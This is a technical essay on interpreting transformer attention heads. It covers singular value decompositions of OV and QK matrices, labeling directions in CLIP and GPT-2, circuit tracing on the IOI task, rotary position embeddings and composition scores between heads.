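| 24.5 | favors the copied answer for locations, the true one for languages | mostly English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

Only 20.18 is a clean match. The list for 21.7 gives no hint that it matters for organizations, though its effect is much smaller than that of 20.18. The list for 24.5 gets the topic right but can't show that the head's effect reverses between locations and languages. Campregher and colleagues count "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" among the "materials" in the list for 19.31, but all three words begin with "al", so the direction may respond to spelling rather than meaning.

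Head 15.17 is the most instructive failure. It favors the copied answer more than any other head in the model, yet its list is almost uninformative. A general copying head may well produce such a list. If a head copies all kinds of content about equally, its singular values are nearly equal, and the SVD returns fairly arbitrary mixtures of what it copies. The head's behavior would be simple to describe ("copy whatever you attend to") even though none of its directions has a theme. A match between the read and write lists would reveal the copying, but the published lists show only one side.

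### Would another direction look just as good?

Even a meaningless direction has top tokens. If the 50,257 token vectors of GPT-2 small were spread evenly, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest token. But tokens with similar meanings or spellings have similar vectors, so a direction that happens to lie near "Monday" will tend to have "Tuesday" among its top tokens too, and the list can seem to have a theme by chance. Millidge and Black saw no themes when they projected the singular directions of random matrices onto tokens, which rules out the simplest version of this worry, that any direction would seem to have a theme.

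A harder baseline is to mix a head's own write directions at random. Any mixture of $v_1$ to $v_{64}$ stays inside the 64-dimensional space that the head can write to, so if the head writes mostly about places, the mixtures probably will too. A readable list would then show what the head writes about, but not that the SVD had found its parts. Molina's results don't rule this out, because they give each layer 11 head a single label (places for 11.2, first and last names for 11.10), so they are weak evidence for splitting heads. Stronger evidence would be directions in the same head that do distinguishable things, such as one for red and one for green.

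*From Weights to Concepts* looks for such differences in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP whose image encoder has 24 layers of 16 heads. CLIP is trained to place images and texts in a shared space, so a write direction from the image encoder can be projected into that space and compared with phrases. The paper labels the 4,096 write directions of the last four layers using 1.35 million phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge.

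Listing the closest phrases often misses part of a direction's meaning. If a direction stands for a red apple and the phrases include only "red" and "apple", the closest phrase covers half of it. The paper therefore writes each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases, with an algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit). At each step, COMP picks the phrase $\gamma$ with the highest value of

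$$\text{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma\rangle + \lambda \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{\gamma' \in S}\,\langle \gamma, \gamma'\rangle$$

where $r$ is the part of the direction that the sum doesn't yet explain and $S$ is the set of phrases already chosen. It then refits all the weights, keeping them non-negative, and repeats until it has, say, five phrases. The second part of the score favors phrases that resemble each other, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

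Some of the results are very specific. Numbering directions from 0, direction 0 of head 23.8 comes out as phrases including "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Direction 0 of head 20.4 comes out as "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The only thing these phrases have in common is that each describes a pair, which is clear only when they are read together.

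GPT-5-mini rated how coherent each set of phrases was, and cosine similarity measured how well the weighted sum reproduced the direction. Picking the phrases closest to the direction gave coherent sets that reproduced it badly. COMP without its coherence term reproduced the direction well but mixed unrelated phrases, and the full version of COMP balanced coherence and fit best. These comparisons are good evidence about how to label a direction, but not about whether it should be labeled at all. COMP selects for coherence, so its sets would probably look fairly coherent for a random direction too. Running it on random mixtures of one head's directions would show how much of the coherence and fit comes from the SVD.

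Even with 50 phrases, the reconstructions are imperfect. The paper attributes the remainder to noise or non-semantic content, and tests this by replacing the write directions in the last layer with their reconstructions. Zero-shot image classification accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the phrases capture most of what matters for classification, but the test covered only one layer, and classification may not depend on everything that layer writes.

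The paper also retrieved the images whose embeddings were most similar to each direction, and a vision model judged that these images generally matched the labels. This check is weaker than it seems, because CLIP's training puts matching images and texts close together. Images near a direction should therefore match phrases near it, whether or not the head uses that direction.

As with the language models, the labels are better closer to the output, with both coherence and fit improving steadily from layer 20 to layer 23. The paper gives two likely reasons: earlier layers carry lower-level features that ConceptNet has few phrases for, and the projection into the shared space is designed for the final residual stream.

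The method is described as "data-free", which is true of the SVD step. The labeling step, however, subtracts the average embedding of the images in CC12M, a large public dataset, to align image and text embeddings. A dataset can therefore still influence the labels, although much less than in methods that label heads from their activations.

### Editing by label

If a label describes what a direction contributes, removing the direction should remove that contribution. *From Weights to Concepts* tests this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background often doesn't fit the bird's habitat, so that a model relying on the background makes mistakes. GPT-5-mini scored every label in the last four layers from 1 to 5 for how closely it related to backgrounds or locations. The edit then set the singular value to zero wherever the score was 3 or more. TextSpan, an earlier method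 that labels whole heads from their activations, gives the natural comparison:

| Edit to OpenCLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Remove whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Remove directions chosen by label | 82.7 | 70.6 |

(The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst.)

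Removing the directions chosen by their labels improved accuracy, while removing random ones slightly lowered it. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a readable list. A stricter control would match the random directions to the chosen ones by head and singular value, since choosing by label might have favored particular heads or strong directions.

To judge whether splitting heads helps, though, the results should be compared with those for whole heads. Removing whole heads raised worst-group accuracy by 20.1 points, and choosing individual directions added 2.6 more. Some of that 2.6-point gain may come from the labeling method rather than the smaller units, because TextSpan and COMP choose their targets differently.

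The other edits had smaller effects. One multiplied each singular value by a factor that depended on how relevant the direction's label was to a classification task. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures, while random factors lowered it slightly on all three. The gains are consistent but hardly large enough to recommend the method for improving a classifier.

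Another edit targeted violent, sexual and other unsafe content. The paper set the singular values of strongly related directions to zero and those of moderately related ones to −1, which reverses what the head writes along them. The test measured how often an unsafe query returned the matching safe item among the top ten results. The edit raised this rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The effect could be small because the labels miss many of the relevant directions, or because other layers and components carry the same content.

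### From a known function to a subspace

Researchers can also find heads with a known function first and then examine what they write, which avoids guessing the function from a list. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of copying heads this way in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Their prompts contain a sequence of random tokens twice, and the first copy ends in a multi-token word or name, such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the end of the second copy, the next token should be "w". They patch one head's output at that point into a prompt whose first half is unrelated, and measure whether "ax", the token after next, becomes more likely once "w" is in place. A head that raises the probability of "ax" is probably carrying the whole word, and they call it a concept induction head. Token induction heads raise the probability of the immediate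 next token in a random sequence.

As a control, they measured the same effect on the token after next in random sequences. In all four models they tested, the largest effects were at least three times smaller, so the concept heads don't just copy several arbitrary tokens at once.

Ablating concept heads and token heads impairs different tasks. In Llama-2-7b, replacing the outputs of the top concept heads with their averages hurt translation and the copying of synonyms and antonyms, but not word-for-word copying. Doing the same to the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. Ablating 32 token heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, made the model paraphrase sentences that it should have repeated exactly.

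Patching shows that the concept heads' output doesn't depend on the language. The experimenters recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese translation of the first word.

This gives the OV matrices of these heads a meaning without any token lists. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, add up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b to get a single matrix,

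$$L = \sum_{h} W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

and use it to filter the residual stream. For each word they take the residual stream at its last token, after a fixed opening such as "She travelled to", and multiply it by $L$. They then test analogies: Athens minus Greece plus China should land closest to Beijing, among all the words in the task. With the concept matrix it does so 80% of the time, against 47% for the unfiltered residual stream. Because $L$ is linear, filtering the three words separately is the same as filtering the result of the unfiltered arithmetic. So $L$ doesn't help by computing anything new about Athens. It helps by shrinking differences that have nothing to do with the analogy, such as spelling, and by enlarging the relevant ones.

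The same construction with the top 80 token heads works better for changes of form, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing". Plural nouns work with either matrix, but plural verbs, which depend more on grammar than meaning, work only with the token heads. As a baseline, Feucht, Wallace and Bau add up the OV matrices of every head in the model. Selecting heads beat this baseline on most of 14 tasks, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives. A sum over 80 randomly chosen heads would be a closer control, because the baseline differs from the concept matrix in how many heads it includes as well as in what those heads do.

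Each head in Llama-2-7b can write in at most 128 directions, but 80 heads are more than enough to cover the model's 4,096 dimensions. The summed matrix has full rank, so it only approximately defines a smaller subspace. When Feucht and colleagues kept only its 256 largest singular values and set the rest to zero, accuracy on the analogies held up. Two heads could write to that many dimensions by themselves, so the 80 heads seem to share much of the space that matters for these tasks, although analogies over limited sets of words may not need many dimensions.

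The causal evidence still applies only to whole heads, because the translation experiment patched their complete outputs. Patching the part of each output inside the 256-dimensional subspace separately from the part outside it would show which part carries the word from the Spanish prompt to the Chinese answer.

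## Which QK directions make a head attend to a token or a position?

A QK direction raises or lowers attention scores, and researchers can measure this effect on a single prompt. It writes nothing to the residual stream, so it has no list of promoted tokens to inspect. In GPT-2 small, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the sum of the 64 SVD terms $t_k = (x_i u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(x_j v_k)$.

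To find out why a head attended from "to" to "Mary", we run the model once, compute the 64 values of $t_k$ for that pair of tokens and sort them. This order can differ a lot from the order of the singular values.

### How few terms carry a score

We still have to choose how many terms from the sorted list to keep. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) start with the smallest term and add terms for as long as the sum stays at or below zero. They treat those terms as noise and the rest as the signal. Suppose a head had only six terms, 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to a score of 14. The four smallest add up to −1, and including the 6 would raise the sum above zero, so 9 and 6 are the signal. They add up to 15, slightly more than the score.

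They applied this rule to GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts, wherever a head was "firing", meaning that it put more than half of its attention on one token. They skipped attention to the first token of the prompt, where GPT-2's heads attend by default. The signal usually consisted of 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three. Counts were also low on short passages of general text, so the result isn't specific to IOI.

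The heads differ in ways that fit their known roles. Inhibition head 8.6 uses roughly the same six terms whenever it fires. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense because checking whether two tokens are the same word means comparing them along many directions. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, uses mainly one. When these heads aren't firing, a few terms still dominate their scores, but they are completely different ones. Strongly negative terms seem to help keep a head from firing, but Franco and Crovella's tracing method leaves them out. The method can therefore suggest why a head attends to one token but not why it doesn't attend to another.

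A large term can also be irrelevant, because a term that adds the same large amount to every token's score tops every list but cancels in the softmax. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore switched to relative attention, which is the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens:

$$r_{ij} = \text{score}_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \neq j} \text{score}_{il}$$

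Here $m$ is the number of tokens that position $i$ can attend to. The split into 64 terms still works if we replace $x_j$ with $x_j$ minus the average of the other tokens' vectors. Any term that raises all the scores equally then becomes zero.

The low counts are also less impressive than they look, because the rule lets positive and negative terms cancel and so would give a short list for almost any set of terms. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their sum would have a standard deviation of 8. If the sum came to 8, the largest four or five terms would be enough to cover it.

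Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ran the control that this calls for. They used Pythia-160M, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, and measured how unevenly the terms contribute to relative attention:

$$S = \frac{\big(\tfrac{1}{64}\sum_k |t_k|\big)^2}{\tfrac{1}{64}\sum_k t_k^2}$$

$S$ is 1 if all terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one term is nonzero. Random numbers from a normal distribution would give about 0.64. For the heads of Pythia's IOI circuit, $S$ falls during training, which means the terms become more uneven. When the experimenters randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, $S$ no longer fell. So the unevenness comes from where the singular vectors point, not just from a few large singular values. The largest contributions often came from terms with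 some of the smallest singular values.

By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough to make up the relative attention in these heads, though some heads stayed much less sparse. The rotation test gives much better evidence than the term counts that heads use the directions the SVD finds. It doesn't show that each direction stands for one concept, since a head could rely on a single direction that mixes several.

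### Following a signal upstream

Once we know which directions a score depends on, we can look for the earlier components that wrote along them. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each reading $x_i u_k$ splits exactly into one part per component. Franco and Crovella rate an earlier head, whose output at position $i$ is $o$, by

$$c = \sum_{k \in \text{signal}} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\;(o\,u_k)$$

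with the sign of each $u_k$ chosen so that $x_i u_k$ is positive. They use $v_k$ in the same way for what earlier heads wrote at position $j$, and the square root divides the gain equally between the two sides. They keep the smallest set of heads that covers 70% of the total, check whether each of those heads was itself firing, and repeat the procedure from there. All of this takes one run of the model and no second prompt. The rating is only approximate, because the exact contribution of $o$ to term $k$ is $\sigma_k (o u_k)(x_j v_k)$, and $c$ leaves out how strongly the key responds.

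Looking only along the signal directions makes it much easier to identify the heads that influence the name movers. When Franco and Crovella used the whole residual stream, heads throughout the middle layers seemed to have an influence, but with the signal directions alone, inhibition head 8.6 stood out. They then traced backwards from the three name movers on all 256 prompts and kept the links that appeared on more than 170 prompts, which left 21 heads. Only 16 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit could appear in a trace that starts there, and 11 of them did, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69.

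The precision is hard to interpret, because a head outside the published circuit may be a false positive or a real part of the circuit that was missed. For example, the fuller trace includes head 2.8, which earlier work on the circuit hadn't discussed. This head attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

To test the links, Franco and Crovella either removed or doubled the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the signal directions. Removing it usually lowered the logit difference and doubling it usually raised it, even though the changes to the vectors were tiny. When they made the change only at the input of the receiving head, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999. But blocking some of the links into name mover 9.6 improved the model's answers, even though it lowered the head's attention scores as intended.

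As a control, they intervened on the same number of singular directions from outside the signal set. This control is weak because the selection rule guarantees that those directions together add nothing to the score. A stricter test would remove a component of the head's output that has the same length but lies in a direction chosen independently of the rule.

The 2025 paper restates the search as a counterfactual. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on that work, Franco and Crovella describe the goal as finding the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. They take the fewest singular directions that add up to the relative attention, then the fewest components whose contributions along those directions add up to it.

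The paper claims a provable causal relationship between these signals and attention. A guarantee of that kind follows from the fact that, in a context of $m$ tokens, any token that gets more than $1/m$ of the attention has positive relative attention. The exponential of such a token's score exceeds the average exponential over all $m$ tokens, which is at least the exponential of the average score. The token's score therefore exceeds the average score, and so also the average score of the other tokens. Removing contributions to the query that add up to the whole relative attention reduces it to zero, so the token can then get at most $1/m$ of the attention, or 5% in a context of 20 tokens.

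This argument covers one attention weight in one head, with the keys and the normalisation held fixed. It doesn't establish whether the model's answer would change, so Franco and Crovella again use interventions to test that.

A token can also have high relative attention without receiving much attention. With scores of 2, 4 and −6 after scaling, the first token has a relative attention of 3 but only 12% of the attention, because the second token takes almost all the rest. If an earlier component lowers the third score to −10, the first token's relative attention rises to 5, but its share of the attention stays at 12%. A method that ranks components by relative attention will credit this component even though it left the first token's share unchanged.

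That is probably one source of the spurious components that led Franco and colleagues to use the real softmax in their 2026 method, ACC++. ACC++ also ranks components and directions in pairs (about 7,500 of them on the query side for a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small), whereas the 2025 method chose the two separately. These are the average sizes of the resulting circuits on IOI prompts:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Links, 2025 method | Links, ACC++ |
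|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The difference is very large for Gemma-2 2B, a bigger model from Google. But ACC++ changed two things at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the reduction came from using the real softmax. The smaller circuits also count as sufficient by ACC++'s own threshold for the attention weight.

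Most ACC++ signals use a single singular direction, which makes them easier to label. Franco and colleagues tested whether a judge could use a signal's written description. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a description only has to do better than chance to pass.

The 2025 work also covers the case that the 2024 paper skipped, in which a head attends to the first token by default. The poster attributes this to "control signals", which are carried in the attended token in GPT-2 and in the attending token in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues note that some of the singular vectors involved are nearly identical in many heads. These shared directions reveal little about the function of any individual head.

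### Matching on content

On one IOI prompt, ACC++ found four heads that each wrote a signal onto the name "Kelly" in "Jack and Kelly", which the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) had earlier reported evidence of a similar feature in Chinchilla, a much larger language model with 70 billion parameters. The paper studied heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and compressed their queries, keys and values into much smaller subspaces. The compressed heads performed as well as the originals on the answer letters of ordinary questions. The query and key subspaces seemed to represent "Nth item in an enumeration", at least to some extent.

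In ordinary multiple-choice questions, the third option is always labelled C, so a head that attends to the third item would behave identically to one that attends to the letter C. These questions therefore can't show which of the two the subspace represents. Lieberum and colleagues separated them by randomising the labels, and found that the enumeration feature only partly explains the heads' behaviour.

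This test is worth copying because geometry alone could explain much of the compression. Suppose the key for each letter were the same on every prompt. Four keys differ from one another in at most three dimensions, so three dimensions would be enough to reproduce the head's relative attention to A, B, C and D exactly, whatever the head was doing. Real keys vary with the context, so the compression isn't quite that trivial. Still, a small subspace is roughly what we should expect with so few options, and only new labels or new kinds of question can show whether it contains the feature that the head uses.

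The same trick of breaking a correlation can find the directions in the first place. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates one variable at a time by contrasting two covariances between queries and keys, and takes the top singular vectors of the difference as bases for the query side and the key side. A simple case shows why this works. Say that a head's query is $q = z\,a + r$ and its key is $k = z' b + s$, where $z$ and $z'$ are $+1$ for plural words and $-1$ for singular ones, $a$ and $b$ are the directions that carry this information, and $r$ and $s$ are everything else. Average the matrix $q^\top k$ over pairs of tokens that agree in number, then over pairs that disagree:

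$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}[q^\top k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{disagree}}[q^\top k] = (a^\top b + R) - (-a^\top b + R) = 2\,a^\top b$$

The matrix $R$, which comes from $r$ and $s$, cancels in the difference, leaving a rank-one matrix whose singular vectors point along $a$ and $b$. $R$ cancels only if it is the same in both groups. If words that agree in number also tend to be closer together, the difference will also contain some information about distance.

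The score is the dot product of $q$ and $k$, so the average score of the agreeing pairs exceeds that of the disagreeing pairs by $2\,a b^\top$ (before scaling). Finding $a$ and $b$ therefore isn't enough to show that agreement in number attracts attention. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the query and the key both encode number, but agreement doesn't change the average score.

Compared with the SVD of the weights, the contrast has the advantage that the researcher knows what the direction is supposed to mean before finding it. The drawback is that it only finds variables that somebody thought of testing. (Other researchers describe the interaction through pairs of learned sparse features, which avoids choosing a variable but requires training a separate dictionary.)

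The weights-first approach has also been used for image models, where the tokens are patches of a picture. According to Franco and colleagues, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) proposed treating the left and right singular vectors of the QK matrix as pairs of interacting feature directions in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*. The two directions in a pair need not resemble each other, so a term can link a patch to similar content or to something quite different. As with OV terms, comparing $u_k$ with $v_k$ gives a first indication of which it does. If $u_k^\top v_k$ is positive, a vector along $u_k$ attracts attention from similar vectors through this term.

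### When position is part of the vector

GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, $p_i$ is the position's vector and $M$ is the QK matrix, the score in the first layer (leaving out normalisation) is

$$(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i M e_j^\top + e_i M p_j^\top + p_i M e_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

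The first product depends only on the two words, and the last depends only on the two positions. The mixed products can raise the score of certain positions for a particular word, or of certain words for a particular position. Each product splits into 64 singular terms, so a researcher can check whether the position-only part of the score uses the same directions as the word-only part. If the two parts use different directions, the head has separate subspaces for position and content.

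The split is no longer exact in later layers, because earlier heads and MLP layers have mixed token and position information. A reasonable substitute is to average the residual stream at each position over many unrelated texts, use that average as the positional part, and treat the rest as content. The texts have to be varied. In templated IOI prompts, the second name nearly always falls in the same few places, so averaging over those prompts would put "is a name" in the positional part. The average also captures only a token's index in the text. The inhibition heads' position signal is about order within the sentence, so most of it would end up in the content part.

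*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly divides queries and keys into parts for layer, position and content, and measures how much each singular term contributes to each kind of interaction. In an image model trained with labels, a few of the top singular terms carry most of each interaction. In the IOI heads of Pythia, by contrast, terms with small singular values often matter most. This difference fits the finding in *SVD-Attention* that singular values were a good guide to which terms the model used in an image model but not in a language model. Because the study scales contributions within each head and each kind of interaction, its results show which terms carry the positional interaction but not how much position matters compared with content.

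For GPT-2, the clearest hint of a positional direction is that head 4.11 attends to the previous token using mainly one term. Franco and Crovella take this to mean that detecting neighbors requires a feature in only one dimension. But this seems hard to do with a single term that measures only position, multiplying a number $f(i)$ from the query by a number $g(j)$ from the key. If $f(5)$ and $f(6)$ are both positive, position 6 prefers position 5 to position 4 only if $g(5) > g(4)$, but position 5 prefers position 4 to itself only if $g(4) > g(5)$. A single term can produce both preferences only if $f$ changes sign from each position to the next, with $g$ alternating in sign and growing in size.

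Two terms can do the job without any such contortions. Let the query's readings be $\cos \omega i$ and $\sin \omega i$, and the key's $\cos \omega(j+1)$ and $\sin \omega(j+1)$. Multiplying them in pairs and adding gives

$$\cos \omega i \,\cos \omega(j+1) + \sin \omega i\,\sin \omega(j+1) = \cos \omega(i - j - 1)$$

which is largest when $j = i-1$, provided that $\omega$ is small enough for the wave not to come round again within the text.

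So what is the one large term in 4.11 doing? It may be raising the scores of many tokens at once, while smaller terms pick out the exact neighbor. The 2024 paper applied its rule to raw scores, where a term that helps every token still counts as signal. Repeating the analysis of 4.11 with relative attention would show whether the large term survives. (Some models also spread previous-token attention over several heads, which complicates matters further.)

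### When position is a rotation

Most recent language models don't add a position vector at all. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out, the rotation comes after $W_Q$ and $W_K$, whereas GPT-2 adds its position vectors before them. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score becomes

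$$(x_i W_Q R_i)(x_j W_K R_j)^\top = x_i\,W_Q R_\tau W_K^\top\,x_j^\top, \qquad \tau = i - j$$

because turning forward by $i$ steps and back by $j$ leaves a turn of $i-j$ steps. The matrix between the two tokens now depends on how far apart they are.

The rotation treats the coordinates of the query and key in successive pairs, each with its own angle, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes. A head with 64 coordinates therefore has 32 planes. In plane $\ell$, moving one token along the text turns the vector by an angle $\theta_\ell$, and the plane's contribution to the score is

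$$\lVert q_\ell \rVert\,\lVert k_\ell \rVert \cos(\tau\,\theta_\ell - \varphi_\ell)$$

where $q_\ell$ and $k_\ell$ are the parts of the query and key in that plane and $\varphi_\ell$ is the angle between them before any rotation. The contribution is a wave in the distance $\tau$. The weights and the content of the two tokens set its height and where it peaks, but its frequency is fixed by the design.

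A common choice is $\theta_\ell = 10{,}000^{-2\ell/64}$, with $\ell$ running from 0 to 31. The fastest plane then turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens, while the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens.

A fast plane helps a head tell nearby positions apart. With $\varphi_0 = 1$, the fastest plane contributes 1 (in units of its height) for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. But it also contributes 0.96 for the token seven places back, because the wave has nearly completed a full cycle since its peak. The next plane turns by 0.75 radians per token. If it also peaks at the previous token, it contributes −0.21 at distance seven. Together the two planes give 2 for the previous token, 1.27 for its neighbors and 0.75 at distance seven. Adding more planes of different speeds makes the peak stand out further.

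Distance has little effect on a slow plane. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the slowest plane has turned by 0.13 radians, which has a cosine of 0.99. A slow plane therefore works much like an ordinary QK term that compares the content of two tokens wherever they are.

Trained models seem to follow this division. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B uses the highest frequencies to build robust positional attention patterns. Overall, though, the model uses the lowest frequencies far more. They suspect these carry meaning, although heavy use doesn't by itself show what the frequencies carry. They also argue that the common explanation for RoPE's usefulness, that it weakens the link between distant tokens, is probably not the main one. The formula is consistent with their argument, since it doesn't force the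 wave to peak at distance zero.

However, even slow planes are somewhat sensitive to distance. At a distance of 10,000 tokens, the slowest plane has turned by 1.3 radians, which cuts the contribution of a perfect match to about a quarter of its full value. In very long texts, this rotation therefore disturbs comparisons unrelated to position.

With RoPE, a head's QK matrix $W_Q R_\tau W_K^\top$ depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, so there is a different SVD for each distance, and anyone splitting the head into singular directions has to choose which matrix to split. For example, take a head with a single rotary plane, and let the columns of both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be $3e_1$ and $e_2$. At distance zero, the singular values are 9 and 1. At a distance where the plane has made a quarter turn, both are 3, so the SVD no longer picks out individual directions.

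ACC++ avoids this by moving the rotation from the matrix to the tokens, so each head again has the single matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$. By analogy with the bias correction, we can replace the query token $x_i$ with $x_i W_Q R_i W_Q^{+}$ and treat the key token likewise. Multiplying by $W_Q$ then gives exactly the rotated query, as long as the columns of $W_Q$ are independent. Franco and colleagues used their version on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, which both use RoPE.

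If each token is rotated by its own position, the singular terms still sum to the correct score, but the direction that seems to cause the attention can depend on how much text came before. Take the same small head, and suppose that the unrotated query and key are both $(1, 0)$ and that both tokens are at the same position. At position zero, the first singular term contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If we add enough text in front to rotate both vectors by a quarter turn, the total is still 1, because the distance between the tokens hasn't changed, but all of it now comes from the second term. This shift is negligible for slow planes and short prompts like those for IOI, but in a fast plane, moving the text by two tokens is enough to change which direction seems responsible.

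An alternative is to use the frequency planes as the units. A head's internal coordinates are arbitrary in GPT-2, but with RoPE, changing them by a matrix $P$ preserves the scores only if $P R_\tau P^{-1} = R_\tau$ for every distance. When all the planes have different speeds, $P$ can rotate and rescale each plane but cannot mix one with another. The planes are therefore real parts of the head, each with its own rank-two matrix, and Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that at least the fast ones have an identifiable function. The individual planes are unlikely to be enough to explain attention to content. The slow planes differ so little over short distances that a head could spread one concept across many of them, and an SVD restricted to the slow planes might then recover it.

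## Do heads communicate through one or two directions?

A QK direction can guide a head's attention only if earlier components have written along it. In GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads do this for the name movers, and Merullo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) measured how many directions the signal occupies. For two of the three kinds of link they examined, it occupied one or two directions. They call such a small shared subspace a communication channel.

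Elhage and colleagues named the three kinds of link after the part of the later head that reads the earlier head's output. In query composition, the output changes the later head's queries, and so where it attends. In key composition, it changes the keys, and so which tokens receive attention. In value composition, it changes what the later head copies. Merullo and colleagues picked one known example of each from the IOI circuit: the inhibition heads feed the queries of name mover 9.9, previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of induction head 5.5, and duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the values of the inhibition heads.

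### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues had also proposed a way to measure such links from the weights alone. The composition score of two matrices is

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W_2$ is the later head's QK matrix for query composition, the transpose of that matrix for key composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head ignores, the score is zero.

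For whole heads the score turned out to be nearly useless. Pairs of heads that are known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues suspect that every head reads from and writes to many subspaces to some extent, which drowns out the important one. The algebra supports them. If we split $W_1$ into its singular terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, the score of a single term is $\lVert v_k^\top W_2 \rVert_F / \lVert W_2 \rVert_F$, and the whole head's squared score is a weighted average of its terms' squared scores:

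$$CS(W_1, W_2)^2 = \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}\; CS(\text{term } k,\, W_2)^2$$

A random direction in 768 dimensions scores about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. If a head has 64 equally strong terms, 63 at this chance level and one at 0.12, the whole head scores 0.039, barely more than a head with no channel.

Scoring the terms one by one reveals an outlier in inhibition head 8.6, the term 8.6.2. Merullo and colleagues number terms from 0, so this is the head's third-strongest term. Its score with name mover 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for its head, while the largest of 64 random draws from a normal distribution would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one dominant term, such as 7.9.6 in head 7.9 and 8.10.1 in head 8.10. Duplicate-token head 3.0 has two terms that stand out, 3.0.1 and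 3.0.2, and these two directions separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well on long sequences of random tokens.

In the key-composition example, no term stood out. Merullo and colleagues draw no conclusion from this about key composition in general, and the amount of information involved may explain the result better than the type of composition. An inhibition head has to pass on roughly one bit (which of two names to avoid), and whether a token is a repeat is also one bit. A previous-token head has to pass the induction head the identity of the preceding token, out of 50,257 possibilities, which is far too much information for one or two directions.

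Because $\sigma_k$ cancels out of the composition score for a single term, a term that the head barely amplifies can score as high as the head's strongest one. The score also doesn't depend on what the heads do on any particular prompt. Term 8.3.0 has the highest score for 9.9 in the whole model, but it plays almost no part in IOI, since removing it lowers the inhibition score (defined below) by less than 0.01.

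Head 8.3's attention patterns on ordinary text suggested that it attends to words that could plausibly come next. To test this, Merullo and colleagues wrote 84 pairs of contexts in which a noun either suits a later verb or doesn't. For example, "book" suits "reading" but not "eating". Head 8.3 gave the suitable nouns about 35% of its attention and the unsuitable ones about 5%. Adding a large multiple of the 8.3.0 write direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the tokens that 8.3 had picked out, but only from 9% to 12% on average and not in every example. The composition score helped identify 8.3 as a head worth studying, but its role remains uncertain.

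When the search starts from the known term 7.9.6, the scores also pick out many of the other heads in the IOI circuit, and computing them doesn't require running the model. This is a weaker result than finding the circuit from scratch, because someone had to know already where to start and which heads to mark.

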